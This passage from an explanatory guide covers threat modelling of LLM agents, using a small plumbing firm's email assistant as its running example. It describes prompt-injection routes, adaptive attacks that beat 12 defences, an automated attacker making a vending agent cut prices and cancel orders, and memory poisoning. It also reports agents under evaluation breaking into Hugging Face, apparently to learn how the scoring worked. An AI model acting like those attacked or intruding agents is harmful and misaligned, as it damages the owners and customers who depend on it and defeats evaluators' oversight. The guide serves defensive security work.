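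Once the limits are in place, someone has to accept the remaining risk. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* requires a named risk owner and says that business staff should be among those who take this role. The record includes the reason for accepting the risk, any other controls that reduce it, and the events that would make the firm reconsider. Reviews are monthly for critical risks, quarterly for high ones, every six months for medium ones and yearly for low ones. The procedure warns against accepting "confused deputy" weaknesses without strong additional controls. The NCSC describes prompt injection as a weakness of this kind.

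An expiry date is stricter than a review date. If everyone forgets a review, the firm goes on accepting the risk. If everyone forgets an expiry date, the acceptance ends and something has to happen. Once MAIL-03 is closed, the plumbing firm could write:

> Until 30 June 2027, the owner of the firm accepts that a stranger's email may make the assistant send that stranger a wrong reply, such as a discount we don't offer. The assistant can't see other customers' records or write to anyone else while it answers. This acceptance covers the current model and tools. If the owner hasn't renewed it by that date, every reply will need approval again.

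The text names the model because this risk, unlike MAIL-03, depends on the model's judgement. If the supplier moves the firm to a cheaper model in March, the acceptance ends early.

The owner should sign only after seeing what the attack could do, preferably in the log from the test copy. A supplier can't accept the risk on the firm's behalf, and neither can Dana, who would have to explain to a customer why the firm had put that customer's address at risk.

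### Keeping a fix in place

A later change can undo a fix without anyone noticing. Programmers guard against this with regression tests, which check that something that once worked still does. They usually run these tests through continuous integration, which tests the software automatically whenever someone changes the code.

In May 2026 Microsoft released two free tools for this kind of work, RAMPART and Clarity. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART as a framework for turning red-team findings and incidents into repeatable tests of an agent. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, developers write the tests in pytest, a common testing tool for Python, and RAMPART runs them after every code change. A test can contain an attack or an ordinary request. RAMPART can repeat a test many times, according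 to Particle.news' *Microsoft Open‑Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Embed AI Safety in Development*.

For MAIL-03, the supplier might write three kinds of test:

- A test that makes the forbidden requests directly, without the model. A single success means that the fix is broken.
- A test that sends the published email many times and watches which tools the assistant calls.
- A test that sends ordinary requests, such as a landlord asking about a boiler in a tenant's flat.

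The ordinary requests matter because the fix might be too strict. A search limited to the landlord's own mail and jobs may find nothing if the tenant booked the job. If that happens often, someone in the office will ask the supplier to turn the limit off, much like when someone switched approvals off in March.

The repeated test needs a sensible pass mark. Suppose the attack in the published email succeeds in 2% of attempts and the supplier tries it 50 times in each test. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If a single success counted as a failure, the test would fail most of the time even though nothing had changed, and the engineers would soon ignore it. If the test fails only at four or more successes, it gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. It would catch a rise in the attack's success rate from 2% to 10% about three times out of four. More attempts per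 test would catch smaller changes but cost more to run.

Tests that don't involve the model are cheaper to run and easier to interpret, so it makes sense to write those first. Block's fixes to goose, such as stripping invisible characters, are well suited to this kind of test.

Clarity is for an earlier stage. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) describes it as a way for engineers to examine their design assumptions before they write code. It takes them through the problem, possible solutions and how each could fail, and saves the results and the team's decisions in human-readable files. A fix is also a new design, so the supplier could use Clarity before building the restricted search. Someone might then think of the landlord. A later engineer could also read in the files why the search has such an inconvenient limit.

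The plumbing firm doesn't write the assistant's code, so it can't run most of these tests itself. It can ask the supplier to include them in its own testing and report any failure to Dana, who then reopens the item. The firm can also spend a few minutes every few months repeating the direct requests on the test copy.

Old tests will still pass after someone publishes a new kind of attack. When Microsoft added seven categories of failure to its taxonomy in June 2026, it told red teams to make testing for them mandatory. A team with closed items could similarly check on paper whether attacks in any new category would get around a fix it has already made. The office manager can schedule this review, along with a check of new ATLAS releases.

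## What these reviews miss

If the plumbing firm closes every item from its review on time, with proof, it has dealt with three attacks on other products. Someone may still attack its assistant in a new way, or in an old way that nobody at the review thought of. The assistant may also do harm without any attacker.

### Attackers who adapt

A review that uses only published attacks misses what an attacker could do after studying the agent's defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

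| Kind of defence | How it should work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Remind the model of its task, or tell it which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | The model learns from examples to resist similar ones | 96–100% |
| Filters | A separate model flags hostile text | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks | The system runs a test that the attacker doesn't know about | One failed every time. The other failed 76% of the time, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

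Fixed tests had not revealed this. AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences that used extra instructions, and 2% of the time against one of the specially trained models. The success rate rose similarly, from 11% to 81%, when CAISI replaced the benchmark's attacks with new ones.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power, and their automated attacks on the filters used each filter's confidence score. An attacker emailing a plumbing firm will rarely have either advantage. But the researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people, with only limited information about the system, beat every defence they faced. On a selection of the tasks, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time.

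All 12 defences rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, and none of them limits what the agent can reach. A walkthrough would therefore mark each of them "blocked only by the model's judgement". The study is a good reason to distrust that verdict, but it isn't evidence against fixed limits, such as a mail tool that refuses unknown addresses. Attackers get past these too, as EchoLeak showed, but only by finding a gap.

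The remedy is to let skilled people attack the system with full knowledge of its defences. Nasr and colleagues recommend this to companies, and suggest that anyone proposing a defence first try to break it by hand. Such testing takes far more work than a morning's walkthrough, and it can't certify that a system is secure, because the most a good test can do, they write, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

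### Automated attackers

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the automated attacker from the discussion of system cards, because human testers couldn't keep up with the company's new models or produce enough examples to train them on. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the attacker with human testers on a copy of the test that Dziemian and colleagues used. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

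In the study by Nasr and colleagues nine months earlier, people had done better than the automated attack. The two comparisons used different models and rules, so they don't measure a trend, but they make it risky to assume that an attack requires a talented person with time to spare.

GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an Andon Labs agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and by July new safeguards were in testing.

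Fifty cents was the lowest price that the system allowed. That limit apparently held, but it was far too low to protect the owner. Reviewers could have noticed this from the design without knowing about the attack. For each control marked "blocked", they can ask what an attacker would gain by going right up to the limit. For example, if the plumbing firm's assistant may offer discounts of up to 90%, an attacker could get a job for a tenth of its price without exceeding the limit.

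OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, so a small firm can't use it to review its own agent. The firm can still benefit by using GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures measure resistance to OpenAI's own attacker, and another attacker may try different attacks. OpenAI kept finding new threats as it continued the training.

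### Threats that teams overlook

People working from a list of threats can still miss most of them. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students used STRIDE, Microsoft's early method with its list of six threats, to analyze an online publishing platform for newspapers with about 50 pages of documentation. Two security experts decided which threats in the method's catalogue applied to the platform and counted how many each team had found.

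These are the results for the ten teams in the first two years:

| | Correct threats | Overlooked threats | Incorrect threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 |
| Team that overlooked the fewest | 53 | 2 | 15 |
| Team that overlooked the most | 8 | 52 | 7 |

On average, the teams overlooked 64% of the threats, and 19% of the threats they reported were wrong. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and permission controls. They overlooked 69%, and 24% of their reported threats were wrong.

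Spending longer didn't seem to help, since the number of correct threats a team found wasn't linked to the hours it spent. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them. A review that feels quick and complete may therefore be a sign that the team has missed threats.

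The participants were students with no practical experience of the method, and experienced engineers might do much better. The study also had no comparison group. But its figures understate how many threats were overlooked, because Scandariato and colleagues could count only those in the catalogue that the students were using.

A walkthrough helps with the first problem, because the group has to give a verdict on every step of the attack, but it doesn't cover attacks the group didn't choose. The plumbing firm traced three cases, while ATLAS has about 68.

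A study in industry found a similar trade-off between depth and breadth. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of analysing threats, risk-first and risk-last. The risk-first participants worked out detailed attack scenarios, discussed whether each was feasible, and found twice as many high-priority threats. The risk-last participants found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The groups' productivity in finding high-priority threats didn't differ, so the risk-first group's advantage may come partly from working longer. Neither group started from published attacks, but a walkthrough also covers a few scenarios in detail, so it would probably miss many smaller problems.

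Language models might fill some of the gaps, although the evidence so far is thin. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight models, in 52 configurations, sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's six categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. The results are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 can find missing threats, because the tests only measured sorting and included small models. A team loses little by giving a current model its map and asking what is missing. Someone still has to check each suggestion, and a model that learned from the public collections may miss the same threats that they omit.

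### Threats that no list contains

A team that relied on the first version of Microsoft's taxonomy could have missed all seven categories that the second version added, and nobody knows how many are still missing.

Chu's survey gives some idea of where to look. For seven of its 28 combinations of target and speed, none of the surveyed papers offers a defence, and researchers have already documented attacks in three of those seven. Only 18 of the papers are mainly about defences, so companies may well have protections they haven't published.

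A team that only reviews attacks a vendor has fixed will never study one that nobody can fix, and it may conclude that most problems are solvable. It could reserve one review a year for an attack with no known defence. That review may not produce a fix, but it would make the team decide whether to accept the risk or switch a feature off.

Slow attacks are also hard to trace. Chu describes text that an attacker plants in one conversation and that takes effect weeks later in an unrelated one, with nothing unusual visible at either point. Researchers using an attack they developed, called MINJA, succeeded in 98.2% of their attempts to plant entries in an agent's memory. A group that follows an email from the inbox to the outgoing reply may stop when the reply looks harmless. The facilitator can end every case by asking what the agent has kept and what that could do next month.

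The usual remedy for threats that nobody has imagined is to bring in people who think differently. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the discovery of new risks among the benefits of asking outsiders to attack a system. It also describes the organiser's choices, including who takes part, how much access they get and what guidance they receive. Each choice limits what the outsiders can find. For example, a team of web security experts will probably find web security problems, and might miss a problem that someone from another field, such as a gas engineer, would notice.

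### What a coverage count hides

After a few reviews, someone will want to report progress as the percentage of ATLAS techniques checked. Security teams have long done something similar with ATT&CK, colouring each technique green on a chart if they have a rule that detects it.

In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) explains how a green box on a coverage chart can mislead. An attacker can usually carry out a technique in several distinct ways, which she calls implementations. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the box is green even though the team would miss the other six. If ten techniques were like this, the chart would show 100% coverage, but the team would detect only 20 of the 80 implementations, or 25%.

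The rules also differ in quality. A rule that looks for a particular file name stops working when the attacker renames the file. Another may be hard to evade but set off by so much ordinary activity that nobody can pick out the attack. Feffer points out that two organisations can show the same green box and have very different defences.

MITRE has tried this way of measuring on Windows. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examined 144 detection rules and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is. A follow-up, *Windows Security Case Study Part 2*, looked at the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. It found that high coverage of the group's techniques could hide implementations that the rules missed and weaknesses against evasion.

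Researchers outside MITRE had raised the problem earlier. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) studied the rules in three commercial security products from October 2022. The products covered 48–55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. When the researchers removed the rules the vendors rated low or medium risk, which busy analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to 25–26%.

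The three products all left the same 53 techniques uncovered, often for good reasons. Some techniques happen on social media or on systems that the products can't observe, and rules for others would produce too many false alarms. Full coverage is therefore a poor target. Virkud and colleagues also looked at 37 specific threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that appeared by name in at least two sets of rules. Vendors sometimes labelled the same behaviour as different techniques, and each label was defensible. Two products could then detect the same attack and get credit for different techniques.

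These studies concern rules that detect attacks on ordinary computers, but the same problem can happen in a design review. The plumbing firm might tick "indirect prompt injection" after tracing a hostile email, which is only one of four routes by which an outsider's text could reach the model. The others are the notes on the booking form, an add-on's description and a saved preference. The firm would do better to record a verdict for each route.

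The more detailed count has a weakness too, because it includes only the routes somebody has thought of. If the office manager discovers a fifth route, the firm's coverage falls from 25% to 20%, even though the firm now understands its system better. If the owner sets a target for coverage, everyone has a reason not to look for more routes.

### Harm without an outside attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the attack.

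A walkthrough begins with something an attacker does, so it tends to miss failures that no attacker causes. These can be quite ordinary. Suppose a customer writes to the plumbing firm that her kitchen smells of gas, and the assistant, which has instructions to fill the diary efficiently, offers her Thursday at ten. It has failed to treat a possible gas leak as an emergency, even though nobody attacked it and every security control worked.

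A safety team therefore has to add questions of its own:

| Subject | What to ask about any agent | What the plumbing firm might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What does the agent do when its instructions conflict, or don't cover the situation? | Does an emergency take priority over a full diary? |
| Incentives | What do its training, instructions and performance figures reward? Could it score well without doing the job? | The supplier reports "messages resolved". Does it count as resolved if the assistant wrongly tells someone that the boiler is safe? |
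| Permissions | What harm could it do with its present access if it pursued the task in the wrong way? Could it change its own limits, tests or logs? | Can it cancel one customer's booking to make room for another? Could it edit the log that Dana checks? |

The team can use the same map to trace what happens when the starting point is a misunderstanding or a badly chosen goal instead of an attacker's text. Controls that the software enforces still count, since a mail tool that blocks unknown addresses will block them whatever the reason for the request. A filter for hostile text won't help because there is no hostile text. A design that looked well protected against prompt injection may therefore have almost no controls to protect the customer from an agent's mistakes.

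These questions are harder to finish than a walkthrough of a published attack, which has a limited number of steps, because there is no limit to the ways an agent can misunderstand a customer. Testing helps less than it does with security flaws, because nobody knows which situation to test. A rule that sends a person every message that mentions gas would be cruder than good judgement, but the gas engineer would probably still want it.

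### The case for checking known attacks anyway

People who defend the practice can reply that attackers reuse ideas. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences by carefully adapting existing attack ideas. They also accept that filters are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. A plumbing firm will probably see more of those than sophisticated ones. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences and noted that familiar software flaws still cause trouble in systems built on language models.

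According to Chu, every surveyed attack on the part of an agent that uses tools has the same cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives a stranger's text the authority of someone entitled to instruct it. If Chu is right, a firm that limits what strangers' text can make its agent do has protected itself against many attacks that it never traced. The trust flaw shared by three companies' coding agents and the attacks that worked on multiple models support the same conclusion.

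If there is only one cause, a team that checked for it once and skipped the case studies would almost always find it, but wouldn't learn where to put the limit. Tracing a case shows which tool, account and exit are involved. A team that has already traced two hostile emails will learn little from a third, and would learn more from the open control page or the poisoned add-on.

The practice also takes more time than it seems to. The plumbing firm's session needs seven people for about three and a half hours, or roughly 25 hours of work. The student teams spent 25.1 hours on average, so if their time sheets added up each member's hours, a morning of walkthroughs takes about as much work as analysing a small system with STRIDE. Later reviews are quicker because once the firm has an accurate map, two people can trace a newly published attack on it in an hour, before anyone has tried the attack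 on the firm.

Some of the benefit of these reviews may not appear in their findings. NCSC-NL (2025), the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, reported from interviews that organisations valued threat modelling for uncovering threats, and perhaps even more for making developers aware of security. A real attack on a similar product might raise that awareness better than an abstract list of threats, though the interviews didn't compare the two.

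A team that can do only one kind of review should first consider how similar its agent is to those that people have attacked. Many attacks on email assistants have been published, so a team building one could sensibly start by tracing two or three of them. For an agent that controls a warehouse crane, the closest published cases may share little beyond the language model, so its owners would do better to begin with a general threat model and the safety questions.

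That advice is based on argument, because no known controlled study has compared walkthroughs of published attacks with other kinds of review. Researchers have run controlled studies of ordinary threat modelling. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), for example, repeated an earlier comparison of two versions of Microsoft's STRIDE method.

*Beyond Automation* (2026), an experiment on a related subject, has a design that would be easy to borrow. It compares people who test a system's security by attacking it, with and without help from a language model. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly assigned one member of each pair to each condition. Everyone had eight hours in the same environment, and the researchers used consistent rules to decide what counted as a separate finding.

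To study walkthroughs, researchers could plant flaws in an agent and ask teams unfamiliar with it to review it. Half the teams would get a set of published attacks, and the other half would get a general list of threats. Some of the flaws should resemble the published attacks and some shouldn't. The researchers would then count the flaws each team missed. The teams with the published attacks would presumably miss fewer of the flaws that resemble those attacks, and the experiment would show how many more of the other flaws they missed, if any.
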